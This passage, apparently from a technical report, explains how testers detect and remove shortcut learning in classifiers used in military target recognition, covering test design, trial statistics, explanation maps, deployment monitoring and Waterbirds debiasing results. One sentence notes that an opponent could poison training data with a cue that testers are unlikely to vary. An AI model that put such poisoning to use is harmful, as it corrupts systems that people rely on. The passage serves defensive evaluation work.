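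### Separating the cue from the category

A test can expose a shortcut only if it includes cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If every truck in the test stands on sand and every car on asphalt, a classifier that has learned "sand means truck" will pass even at dawn, in rain or with a new camera, as long as it can still recognise the sand.

Once the test includes trucks on asphalt and cars on sand, testers can compare accuracy on these groups with accuracy on the usual pairings. A drop on one surface is not enough to show a shortcut, because dark asphalt might make every vehicle harder to see, which would lower accuracy for both trucks and cars. A classifier that associates asphalt with cars will do worse on trucks there but may do better on cars.

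Testers therefore need vehicles of both categories on each surface. *Developing Scene Understanding Neural Software for Realistic Autonomous Outdoor Missions* (Tunick and Meyers, 2017), from the US Army Research Laboratory, reports running a general image classifier on photographs of army tanks in nine settings, including a dust storm, tall vegetation, a wet city street and a snowy forest. Such photographs can show whether a classifier still finds tanks in unusual surroundings, but a program that called every picture a tank would also pass. Tunick and Meyers did include counterexamples in another test, where they combined a network that recognises objects with one that recognises places to detect baseball games. They tried the combination on pictures of people playing other sports on grass, and it did not mistake any of them for baseball.

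### From intended use to a pass mark

Testers first describe where and how people will use the classifier. For a drone, this covers the region, season, altitude and sensor, as well as the military vehicles the classifier should recognise and the civilian ones it will encounter.

They then list the factors that could act as cues, and can start with those in the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). These include weather (cloud, rain, sun angle and visibility), terrain (vegetation, surface composition and snow) and background (pedestrians, wildlife and other vehicles). The training data may suggest more. If 95% of the trucks in the training pictures stood on sand, the surface belongs on the list. The camera also belongs there if the team used a different one for each category. A background-only control can show that useful cues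 exist outside the vehicle, but not which ones they are.

The guidebook also notes that testing becomes harder if the factors are too broad or too narrow. For example, a terrain category called "soil" would combine wet and dry soil, which reflect radar pulses differently.

Next, testers build scenarios in which each cue a is equally common in every category y, so that P(a | y) is the same for every y. For example, they can use equal numbers of trucks and cars on each surface. Factors such as surface and camera angle should also vary independently. If every picture on sand comes from a camera at 15° and every picture on asphalt from one at 60°, testers can't tell whether the surface or the angle caused an error.

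The results should give the number of trials, false alarms and missed targets for each group as well as the average. In the earlier example of rare targets, the average hid the problem with bare soil.

Testers should set the pass mark for the worst group before they see any results. Otherwise, someone who wants the system to pass can merge a bad group with a good one or dismiss its conditions as unrealistic. The pass mark should also suit the number of trials per group. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time in each of 120 groups, and the testers run 50 trials per group. By chance alone, about one group will score 78% or lower. A rule that every group must score at least 80% would reject this classifier about two times in three. Running more trials per group or retesting the worst groups with fresh data would make such a rejection less likely.

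The people who will use the system should help choose what to measure. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that common summary scores give equal weight to precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of targets found. In most missions, the two are not equally important. When the system guides a weapon, a false alarm may kill a civilian, while a missed target may endanger the soldiers who rely on the weapon.

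Developers who know the test scenarios can adjust a model until it passes them without fixing the underlying fault. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore calls for an independent test dataset that developers never see, that contains none of the training examples, and that covers both familiar and new conditions. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and checking whether the test is missing combinations of features that occur in the field.

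### Changing one factor at a time

Test results are easiest to interpret when the vehicle stays the same and only one other thing changes. For example, the accuracy of one of Xiao and colleagues' networks fell by about 14 percentage points when only the background changed.

Testers need many pairs of pictures to see whether a change in conditions, such as the surface under a truck, makes a consistent difference. Tunick and Meyers found that slight differences in brightness, blur or cropping could change the five labels that their classifier ranked as most likely. If a classifier labels a truck correctly on asphalt and incorrectly on sand in one pair of pictures, a slightly different crop might have reversed the result.

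Changing one factor at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two conditions are combined. Suppose a drone's classifier mistakes tractors for tanks only on sand and only from a low angle. Testers who start with a tractor on asphalt seen from 60° will find no error if they move the tractor to sand or lower the camera to 15°, unless they make both changes in the same test.

### Crossing the factors or covering every pair

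Crossing the factors means testing every combination. Five terrains, four camera angles, three kinds of weather and two times of day give 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. A crossed test can find any failure that depends on these factors, whether it occurs under one condition or only when four combine.

Longford (2018), in *Experiments in Synthetic Data*, found a failure of this kind by varying only two factors. Working with Forensic Architecture, a group that investigates human rights violations, Longford used 3D software to produce pictures of one or several tanks in bare or more detailed surroundings. A small network trained on ImageNet missed far more tanks when there were several in detailed surroundings than in any other combination. Longford thought this was probably because the network had not learned from similar pictures, but did not test this explanation. The experiment also doesn't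 show that the network had learned a shortcut.

Testers can save work by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. The drone's four factors produce 71 pairs, such as "sand and 15°" or "fog and night". Terrain and angle alone form 20 pairs, so the plan needs at least 20 scenarios. The following plan uses exactly 20, one in each cell.

| Terrain | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
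| Sand | clear, day | rain, night | fog, day | clear, night |
| Bare soil | rain, night | fog, day | clear, night | rain, day |
| Grass | fog, day | clear, night | rain, day | fog, night |
| Woodland | clear, night | rain, day | fog, night | clear, day |
| Town | rain, day | fog, night | clear, day | rain, night |

The plan tests every terrain and every angle in each kind of weather and at both times of day. Each scenario must still include both military and civilian vehicles, or the plan would create a new link between the conditions and the vehicle category.

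Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point would take 11 scenarios and cover only 36 of the 71 pairs. It would miss the tractor on sand at 15° unless the starting point included one of those conditions. The 20-scenario plan would include it. Longford's failure also involved just two factors, so a plan that covered every pair would have included that combination.

But the 20-scenario plan leaves out 100 of the 120 combinations. For example, it includes sand at 45° only in fog, so it would miss a failure that occurs with that pairing only in clear weather. Covering every set of three conditions would take at least 60 scenarios. When the classifier fails in a scenario, testers need further trials to find out which conditions are responsible.

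### How many trials it takes

Suppose each trial shows the classifier one civilian vehicle, and a false alarm counts as a failure. If the classifier fails with probability p, independently each time, the probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a classifier that fails at least 1% of the time, this is at most 0.99^n. To ensure that such a classifier has no more than a 5% chance of passing, testers need

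0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07,

or 299 trials without a failure. Statisticians describe the result as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The 5% refers to how often a bad classifier would pass, and does not mean that a classifier that has passed has a 95% probability of being good.

If the classifier has to meet this standard in all 120 combinations, the test takes 120 × 299 = 35,880 trials. Checking for missed targets in the same way would take another 35,880 trials with military vehicles.

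Even a very good classifier would almost certainly fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every combination would make about 36 errors in 35,880 trials, and one error is enough to reject it. To have a 90% chance of passing, a classifier could fail only about three times in a million trials. Testers can allow some failures, but they then need more trials to support the same conclusion. Allowing one failure per combination raises the number of trials needed for each from 299 to 473.

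Severe faults take far fewer trials to find.

| Failure rate to detect or rule out | Trials per combination | Trials for 120 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 600 |
| 10% | 29 | 3,480 |
| 1% | 299 | 35,880 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 359,400 |

If a shortcut causes false alarms for half the civilian vehicles on bare soil, a few trials on bare soil would almost certainly reveal it. A team with a limited budget could therefore run five trials in every combination of conditions, then run more in those where the classifier failed. This would probably find the worst shortcuts but would not show that the remaining errors are rare.

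Covering every pair reduces the number of scenarios but provides weaker assurance about each one. Suppose a team runs 15 trials in each of the 20 scenarios and sees no failure in all 300. It can be 95% confident that the average failure rate across these scenarios is below 1%. Each terrain appears in only 60 of the trials, so the limit for a single terrain is about 5%, and for a single scenario, with 15 trials, it is about 18%. The test gives no direct evidence about the other 100 combinations.

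An average can also hide a complete failure. If a classifier always fails in one of the 120 combinations and never in the others, its average failure rate is 0.83%, which meets a requirement of less than 1%.

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Video frames from one pass over a truck are nearly identical, so the classifier will tend to get them all right or all wrong. A common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per pass and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten frames per pass and a correlation of 0.5, 300 frames provide about as much information as 55 independent trials. If the classifier gets all 300 right, the testers can rule out only failure rates above roughly 5%, compared with 1% if the frames were independent.

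Testers sometimes count earlier evidence so that they need fewer new trials. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends doing this with Bayesian statistics, which combine prior knowledge with new results. If the earlier evidence was worth 200 trials without a failure, about 100 more would meet the same standard. But if the earlier pictures all showed tanks on sand and tractors on grass, a classifier that relied on the ground would have passed those 200 trials. Earlier trials should count only if they separated the cue from the category, for example by also showing tanks on grass and tractors on sand.

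### New places, new sensors and live trials

Data from a new place or sensor can expose cues that testers did not list, because many properties change at once. Shaya's radar network lost 74 percentage points in new scenes, and testers did not have to guess beforehand which property of the ground mattered.

However, such a test does not identify the cause of a failure. To explain why its experimental program failed to find missiles, the Air Force would have had to vary the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles separately. New data can also contain the same spurious cue as the old data, as happened with patients' positions in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study.

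Live trials use the actual sensor on real vehicles and people, including people trying to deceive it. Marines got past DARPA's detection software using somersaults and a cardboard box, tactics that a list of terrains, angles and weather would not have included.

Time limits how many live trials a team can run. If each takes ten minutes to set up and run, 299 trials take about 50 hours, and the full 35,880 take almost 6,000 hours, or about 750 eight-hour days. Testers also have to wait for fog or snow, and they cannot recreate the exact light in which a failure occurred to repeat it.

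The guidebook on autonomous systems suggests using small, inexpensive platforms for early tests, but notes that they may not behave like the final system. This matters particularly for learned shortcuts, because a classifier may pass on a cheap drone and fail on the final system, or the reverse, if their cameras differ.

### Simulated scenes and the gap from real data

A simulator can place the same truck on sand, grass and asphalt. It can also produce combinations that rarely occur or would be dangerous to stage. At one second per trial, it could complete the 35,880 trials in about ten hours. The Department of Defense nevertheless uses simulation to complement live testing, not replace it. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real conditions the "reality gap".

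Longford measured part of this gap for a single picture. The classifier gave the label "tank" a score of 98.5% for a real photograph of a Russian T-72. Longford then built a 3D copy of the scene and rendered it several times with different software settings. The classifier's score varied with the settings, although the tank and viewpoint stayed the same. A tester who saw a lower score in a simulated forest could not immediately tell whether the forest or the rendering had caused it. We can't judge how large the effect usually is from one photograph, especially one chosen because the classifier was confident about it.

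Longford also compared real and rendered pictures using the network's scores for all 1,000 of its categories. In a plot of these scores, rendered tanks in bare landscapes were shifted slightly but systematically from real ones. The shift seemed smaller for rendered tanks in detailed surroundings, where the points were more scattered. The network was therefore responding to some difference between the bare scenes and real photographs, although the plot does not show what it was.

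The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends a related check for synthetic data. Testers apply principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to the real and synthetic data separately. Very different results suggest a flaw in the synthetic data, but similar results are less informative because a classifier can use a faint trace of image processing that hardly affects the main directions.

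The same guidebook explains why a simulator might make a classifier look better than it is. The real environment may have properties that the simulator lacks, and a learned model can be sensitive to details that people consider irrelevant. If real sand has a texture that triggers false alarms and simulated sand is smooth, those false alarms won't appear in the simulated test. More detailed simulation takes more computing time, so testers have to balance realism against the number of trials.

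Using the same simulator for training and testing can also hide shortcuts. If its library contains a highly detailed tank and a crude tractor, a classifier could learn to tell them apart by the amount of surface detail. It would then pass every test that uses the same library, whatever the terrain or weather. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developer. One with its own vehicle models would probably expose this shortcut.

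Testers can check a simulator by running some of the same scenarios live. Suppose it predicts a failure rate of 1% for a scenario where the real rate is 10%. In 50 live trials, the classifier would fail about five times on average, compared with 0.5 if the simulator were right. If the testers decide beforehand to reject the simulator's prediction after three or more failures, they have an 89% chance of detecting this error. If the real rate were 1%, they would have a 1.4% chance of wrongly rejecting the prediction.

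Checking all 120 combinations this way would take 6,000 live trials. Checking only the 20 scenarios in the table would take 1,000, but the results might not apply to the other 100 combinations. The Department of Defense cautions that existing methods cannot validate a simulation in conditions where testers have no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly.

### How military testers apply these methods

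In 2023 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a study of AI testing for the Air Force. Its chapter *Definitions and Perspectives* distinguishes between sound data, which contain valid examples of what the system will receive, and complete data, which cover everything it might receive. Completeness is much harder to achieve. The committee concluded that no single dataset could capture every possible scenario, and that even finding the gaps could be very difficult. Developers could fill gaps with simulated data only after identifying them.

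The National Academies' chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reported that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The committee was certain that models in use would encounter conditions absent from their training data. It also found that testers did not always know what standard to apply. Testers need clear requirements to set a pass mark, but according to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), they struggled to define them both for a model on its own and for the larger system that contained it.

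Guidance from 2024 and 2025 answers some of these criticisms by describing how to plan tests, withhold data and check simulations, but the number of possible conditions remains a problem. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions, compared with the 120 in the drone example. Its guidebook recommends designed experiments and sequential testing, though it does not claim that they guarantee success. Designed experiments use a small set of conditions chosen to provide as much information as possible, while sequential testing uses earlier results to decide what to test next.

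The guidebook on AI-enabled systems is more critical of designed experiments. Testers usually assume that performance changes smoothly between the conditions they try. If a classifier is right 95% of the time at 30° and 93% at 60°, they might estimate about 94% at 45°. Such estimates are often reasonable for an aircraft's fuel consumption, but a learned model can fail abruptly between two conditions where it works well. The guidebook therefore concludes that designed experiments tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are. It adds that testing only selected combinations of conditions may also miss the worst behaviour. It recommends measuring average performance with a designed experiment and searching separately for the worst cases, using each result to choose the next test.

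These limits explain the proposed division of work between simulation and live testing. The guidebook cites a plan by the Defense Science Board, a group of advisers to the Pentagon, in which testers simulate thousands of cases and compare the results with the required standard. They then run live trials at the extremes of the system's performance to check whether it behaves as simulated. The plan reserves expensive live trials for the cases where a simulator error would matter most, but it still depends on the simulator to identify those extremes.

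Testers may not have the access that such a plan requires. In some systems, the government cannot run the classifier separately from the rest of the weapon or vehicle, so testers cannot feed it thousands of pictures directly. They also need the version of the software that will be used, because developers often compress a model to fit the computer on a drone, which can change its output. The Department of Defense therefore tells testers in its manual to consider the effects of compression.

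The National Academies' committee expected that models would need regular updates as conditions changed, and that each retrained version would need testing under both the old and new conditions. A simulator could repeat the drone's 35,880 trials overnight. But the new version might respond to different details of the simulated pictures, so testers would also have to repeat at least some of the live trials.

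## Finding a cue that no tester thought to vary

The 120 combinations in the drone test vary terrain, camera angle, weather and time of day, so they mainly expose shortcuts that involve one of these. Suppose the pictures of military vehicles in the training set came from an archive that prints a small catalogue number in the corner of each picture, and the pictures of civilian vehicles came from somewhere else. If the test pictures come from the same two sources, a classifier that relies on the number will pass in all 120 combinations. If none of the test pictures has a number, accuracy may drop in every combination, but the results won't show that the missing number is the cause. A classifier that has also learned something about shape might pass this test, then mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one in use because the picture has text in the same corner.

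Testers can add factors, but the test soon becomes too large to run. Ten more factors with two values each would turn 120 combinations into 122,880, which would require almost 37 million trials at 299 per combination. Covering only pairs of conditions takes far fewer scenarios, but someone still has to think of each factor first. An opponent could exploit this by planting a cue in the training data, an attack that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists under data poisoning. The opponent would presumably choose a cue that testers are unlikely to vary.

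Researchers therefore also examine the trained classifier for signs of what it uses.

### Explanation maps and local surrogate models

Saliency maps, which DeGrave and colleagues used to look for cues in X-rays, are also called explanation maps or heatmaps. Some methods for making them calculate how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the output itself among the pixels. It starts at the network's last layer and works backwards, splitting the relevance R_j of each unit j among the units that feed into it:

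R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 1 and 2, they receive 2 and 4.

These methods need access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one that does not, called LIME. It builds a local surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the classifier for pictures similar to the one in question. LIME divides the picture into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the classifier's output each time. It then looks for patch weights w that make

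Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)²

as small as possible, while allowing only a few weights to differ from zero. Here z is an altered picture, z′ records which patches are still visible, f(z) is the classifier's probability for the category, and π(z) gives more importance to pictures close to the original.

Suppose a picture has only two patches, a truck and the sand around it. The classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.95 for the whole picture, 0.93 with the truck greyed out, 0.10 with the sand greyed out and 0.08 with both greyed out. All four values fit the formula 0.08 + 0.02 × truck + 0.85 × sand, where each word stands for 1 if that patch is visible and 0 if it is greyed out. The weight for sand is much larger than the weight for the truck, so this answer depends almost entirely on the sand.

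LIME cannot explain every cue by highlighting patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no patch is responsible for the label. Traces of a particular camera would cause the same problem.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether such explanations help people notice a shortcut. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

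The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students then said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Ten of the 27 trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing which patches influenced the classifier's answers, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

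The researchers deliberately trained the classifier to rely on snow, so the experiment does not show how often classifiers learn such cues unintentionally. They also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. Almost half of the students had suspected the snow after ten pictures, probably because two of the pictures were counterexamples. An explanation would reveal more if the cue were unusual, but people might also find it harder to interpret.

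The same paper describes a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted online newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Training it without many of these words lowered its accuracy on held-out posts to 88.6% but raised its accuracy on the websites to 69.0%.

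### The source tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small local patterns in a picture. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 82% and 80% respectively.

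The network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

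Inspecting thousands of maps one by one takes too long, so they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups. It shrinks all the maps for a category to the same size, measures how similar they are and looks for well-separated clusters, which a person then examines. For horses it found four clusters. The maps in one highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The maps in the remaining two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

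SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had extended each picture by repeating the pixels at its border. In aeroplane pictures the added strips were usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. The researchers had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 categories. Changing how they filled the strips strongly affected the network's output. A tester who varied only the contents of the photographs could easily have missed this cue, because the developers' software added it afterwards.

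Someone still has to recognise what a cluster of maps has in common. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, automate more of the search by comparing the classifier with two helper models. One helper learns to recognise a suspected attribute, such as the type of background, and the other learns the original task from data where that attribute is roughly balanced. If the classifier's map resembles the first helper's map in ways that the second helper's map does not explain, the shared regions probably belong to the shortcut. Grouping pictures by these regions helped the researchers find subsets that contained a large share of the classifier's errors. But the first helper needs labels for the attribute, so the method can only locate a cue someone already suspects.

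### Asking a language model to propose cues

In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to suggest the cues. They tested their method mainly on classifiers trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

The language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program then checks which patterns correlate with a particular label and keeps the ten whose correlation also holds in a separate part of the data.

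A pattern in the data may not influence the classifier, so the program next tests whether it does. It first checks examples where the pattern is present but the label that usually accompanies it is wrong, to see whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often. If so, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier then assigns the usual label a lower probability, that counts as evidence that it relied on the pattern.

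This confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT, a 2018 language model that developers often adapt for classification, and six for RoBERTa, a similar model. The only pattern not confirmed for either was "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction in the data by ten, but neither classifier depended on it, so a search based only on correlations would have wrongly flagged it as a shortcut.

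As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to reviews, where positive and negative words also predict the label. The method confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. They had expected this, because such words are part of what the classifier is meant to recognise, and the rewritten reviews kept the same sentiment. They ran this check on only one trained model for each of two datasets.

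The method cannot find cues that are hard to express as a short rule, such as a topic or style of writing. Removing a pattern can also change other things in the text, though the correct answer stayed the same in 94 of the 100 accepted rewrites that the researchers checked. Several of the patterns were biases that researchers had been describing since 2018, so the language model's training data may have included descriptions of them. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that the model can discover new ones.

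### Laughter behind the applause

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes tried a similar idea on sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026). They chose five target sounds and paired each with another sound that often accompanies it. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings where the companion was always present with the target, and another on recordings without the companion. They then tested the first classifier on target recordings with and without the companion. A significant drop in its score without the companion meant it had learned a shortcut.

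| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without companion | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Continuous sound |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The score is the average of the accuracy on target recordings and the accuracy on all others, so a classifier that never recognised the target would get 0.5. Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut.

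To find the cues, the researchers silenced different tenth-of-a-second segments of each recording and measured the effect on the classifier's output. They kept only the most influential 10% of each recording and asked six audio-language models to describe it. Another language model summarised the descriptions of 30 recordings per category as a few recurring concepts. The researchers kept a concept if at least three of the six audio models supported it.

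The lists clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. The fourth, wind, appeared only as "Continuous Sound", so an auditor would have to listen to the recordings to identify it. The lists contained no clock for the dog classifier and no companion sounds for the five classifiers trained without them. Having no false alarms in six cases is encouraging, but a method with a 39% false-alarm rate would still produce none in six cases about 5% of the time.

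An auditor who did not know which cues to expect would also have more to sort through. The list for the applause classifier trained without laughter included "Beep" and "Explosion". The researchers attribute the beeps to music that the silencing cut off abruptly, and the explosions to audio models that misidentified the clapping.

The dog and clock pair matters most for interpreting the result. The audio models might have reported laughter because it was loud, whether or not the applause classifier used it. The clock was also present but did not appear in the list, which suggests that the method responds to what the classifier uses. But this is a single case, and a ticking clock may be easier to miss than laughter.

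### When explanations mislead

Explanation maps can highlight something just because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats; in the second, on half of each; and in the third, on none. Only the networks trained on the first version had reason to use the watermark as a cue. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, so they had learned the shortcut.

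The maps barely reflected this difference. Five common methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a test picture contained the watermark, even for networks trained without it. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance, while whether it had been informative or evenly distributed in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the classifier, produced similar maps.

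Clark and colleagues question whether the highlighted tag on the horse photographs was good evidence of a shortcut. The neural network's map did highlight the horse in a photograph with the tag, which suggests the maps depended partly on the classifier. But Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of LRP for the two classifiers, so this comparison is inconclusive. Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car is much stronger evidence and does not depend on the maps being right.

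A map can also fail to show the cue at all. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), an artificial patch in the training pictures led a network to mistake sheep without the patch for cows. The map for one of these errors highlighted the sheep, because the patch was not in the picture. Someone would have had to look at the training data to find the patch.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation on networks that relied on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The explanations could reveal the tag and the stripes if the user knew what to look for and chose suitable pictures. They were much less reliable for the blur, and some explanation maps highlighted a tag that the network did not use.

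They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who did not know about a possible spurious cue, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among those who knew about the cue, the only participants who rejected it were using a method that measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the user has defined in advance.

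These results are less favourable than those of the husky experiment, possibly because snow is easier to recognise as a problem and Ribeiro's participants all had training in machine learning. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may help detect unknown cues. *Hide and Seek* (2026) measures how much a classifier uses a concept by hiding that concept in a picture. As researchers made a planted shortcut more common in training, the measured importance of the real concepts fell along with the classifier's accuracy on pictures without the shortcut (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets). An auditor might therefore notice that a classifier relies too little on the intended cues before knowing what it uses instead.

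### Testing a suspected cue directly

The best response to these problems is to treat an explanation as a suggestion and test it by changing the suspected cue. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) counts a map as an explanation only if deleting what it highlights changes the classifier's score more than deleting random areas, the centre of the picture or its edges. This comparison guards against maps that merely highlight conspicuous objects. DeGrave and colleagues made a similar comparison when they swapped random patches as well as the markers on X-rays.

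Removing a cue does not always reveal whether a classifier uses it. Suppose a classifier labels a vehicle "military" if the picture has either a catalogue number or bare soil. Deleting the number from a picture with bare soil would not change the label, but adding the number to a picture of a civilian vehicle on asphalt would show that the classifier uses it. Edits can also leave marks, such as a smooth rectangle where the number used to be, so researchers need to make comparable edits elsewhere in the picture as a control. A cue that covers the whole picture may be hard to change without also altering the vehicle.

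### Monitoring a classifier in use

Some shortcuts will get past both the tests and the search for hidden cues. Monitoring after deployment can catch some of these, but the usual methods work best when an input looks unusual or the classifier is uncertain. An input that triggers a shortcut may look ordinary, and the classifier may be confident about it.

One kind of monitor compares the numbers that the network computes internally for a new picture with those for the training pictures, and warns that the picture is unfamiliar if they are far apart. This can detect a new sensor or a snowstorm. But a tractor on bare soil may produce numbers close to those for the tanks in the training data, because the network has learned much more about soil than about the shapes of vehicles. In the earlier example of rare targets, 45 of the false alarms involved civilian vehicles on bare soil. If the monitor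 flags 5% of all vehicles, and is no more likely to flag these 45 than others, it will catch about two of them. A monitor based on a separate network might respond to the tractor's shape, but could also flag many harmless differences.

Another check, comparing confidence with accuracy, can miss the problem before deployment, as it would with the two-cue classifier. After 35 training steps, the classifier gave its answer a probability of 94% for ordinary examples and 86% for counterexamples, although it got all the counterexamples wrong. On data like the training data, its average confidence was 94% and its accuracy 95%, so it seemed well calibrated. If it were deployed where half of the vehicles were counterexamples, its accuracy would fall to 50%, but its average confidence would fall only to 90%.

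A team that knew the right answers could detect this quickly. Suppose it checks 20 of the classifier's answers at random and investigates if six or more are wrong. It would have a 98% chance of catching the classifier that is right half the time, and only about a 1% chance of investigating one that is right 90% of the time. But the right answers are hard to get, especially after a strike. Without them, the team can still track how often the classifier raises an alarm. If a unit in the rare-target example moved to a district where every vehicle stood on bare soil, alarms would rise from about 64 to 505 per 1,000 vehicles. That should prompt an investigation, although the count alone would not show whether the extra alarms were false.

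The system can also refer uncertain cases to a person. With the two-cue classifier, a confidence threshold of 90% would refer every counterexample and no ordinary example. This works only because the classifier has learned something about shape, which lowers its confidence when shape and background conflict. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with stacked pictures, replacing the vehicles did not change the distribution of scores, so no confidence threshold could have picked out the pictures in which the two cues conflicted. A rule based on outside information, such as referring an image when the radar angle is far from those in the library, avoids this problem, but only for conditions that someone has already identified as risky.

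## Removing a shortcut by changing the data or the training

Once testers know which cue a classifier relies on, its developers can try to remove the shortcut. They can add or edit training pictures, make some pictures count for more in the loss, or retrain part of the network. On the most common benchmark, these methods have raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to between 87% and 93%, while average accuracy fell by about two to four points. Most of these methods need someone to label the cue in at least some pictures.

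### The Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule based only on the background would classify 95% of these pictures correctly.

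Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy alongside an average weighted by each group's share of the training data. Removing the shortcut can lower this average, as in the example of trucks and cars.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Pictures that need a background label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | none |
| Reweighting the groups | 95.1% | 88.0% | training and validation |
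| Minimising the worst group's loss (Group DRO) | 93.5% | 91.4% | training and validation |
| Upweighting a first model's errors (Just Train Twice) | 93.3% | 86.7% | validation only |
| Retraining the last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | validation only |

Developers use the validation set, a separate set of pictures, to compare settings such as the length of training. All the results are for ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, but they come from three papers in which the networks were tuned differently. Sagawa and colleagues obtained the first three results.

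### Adding, masking and swapping backgrounds

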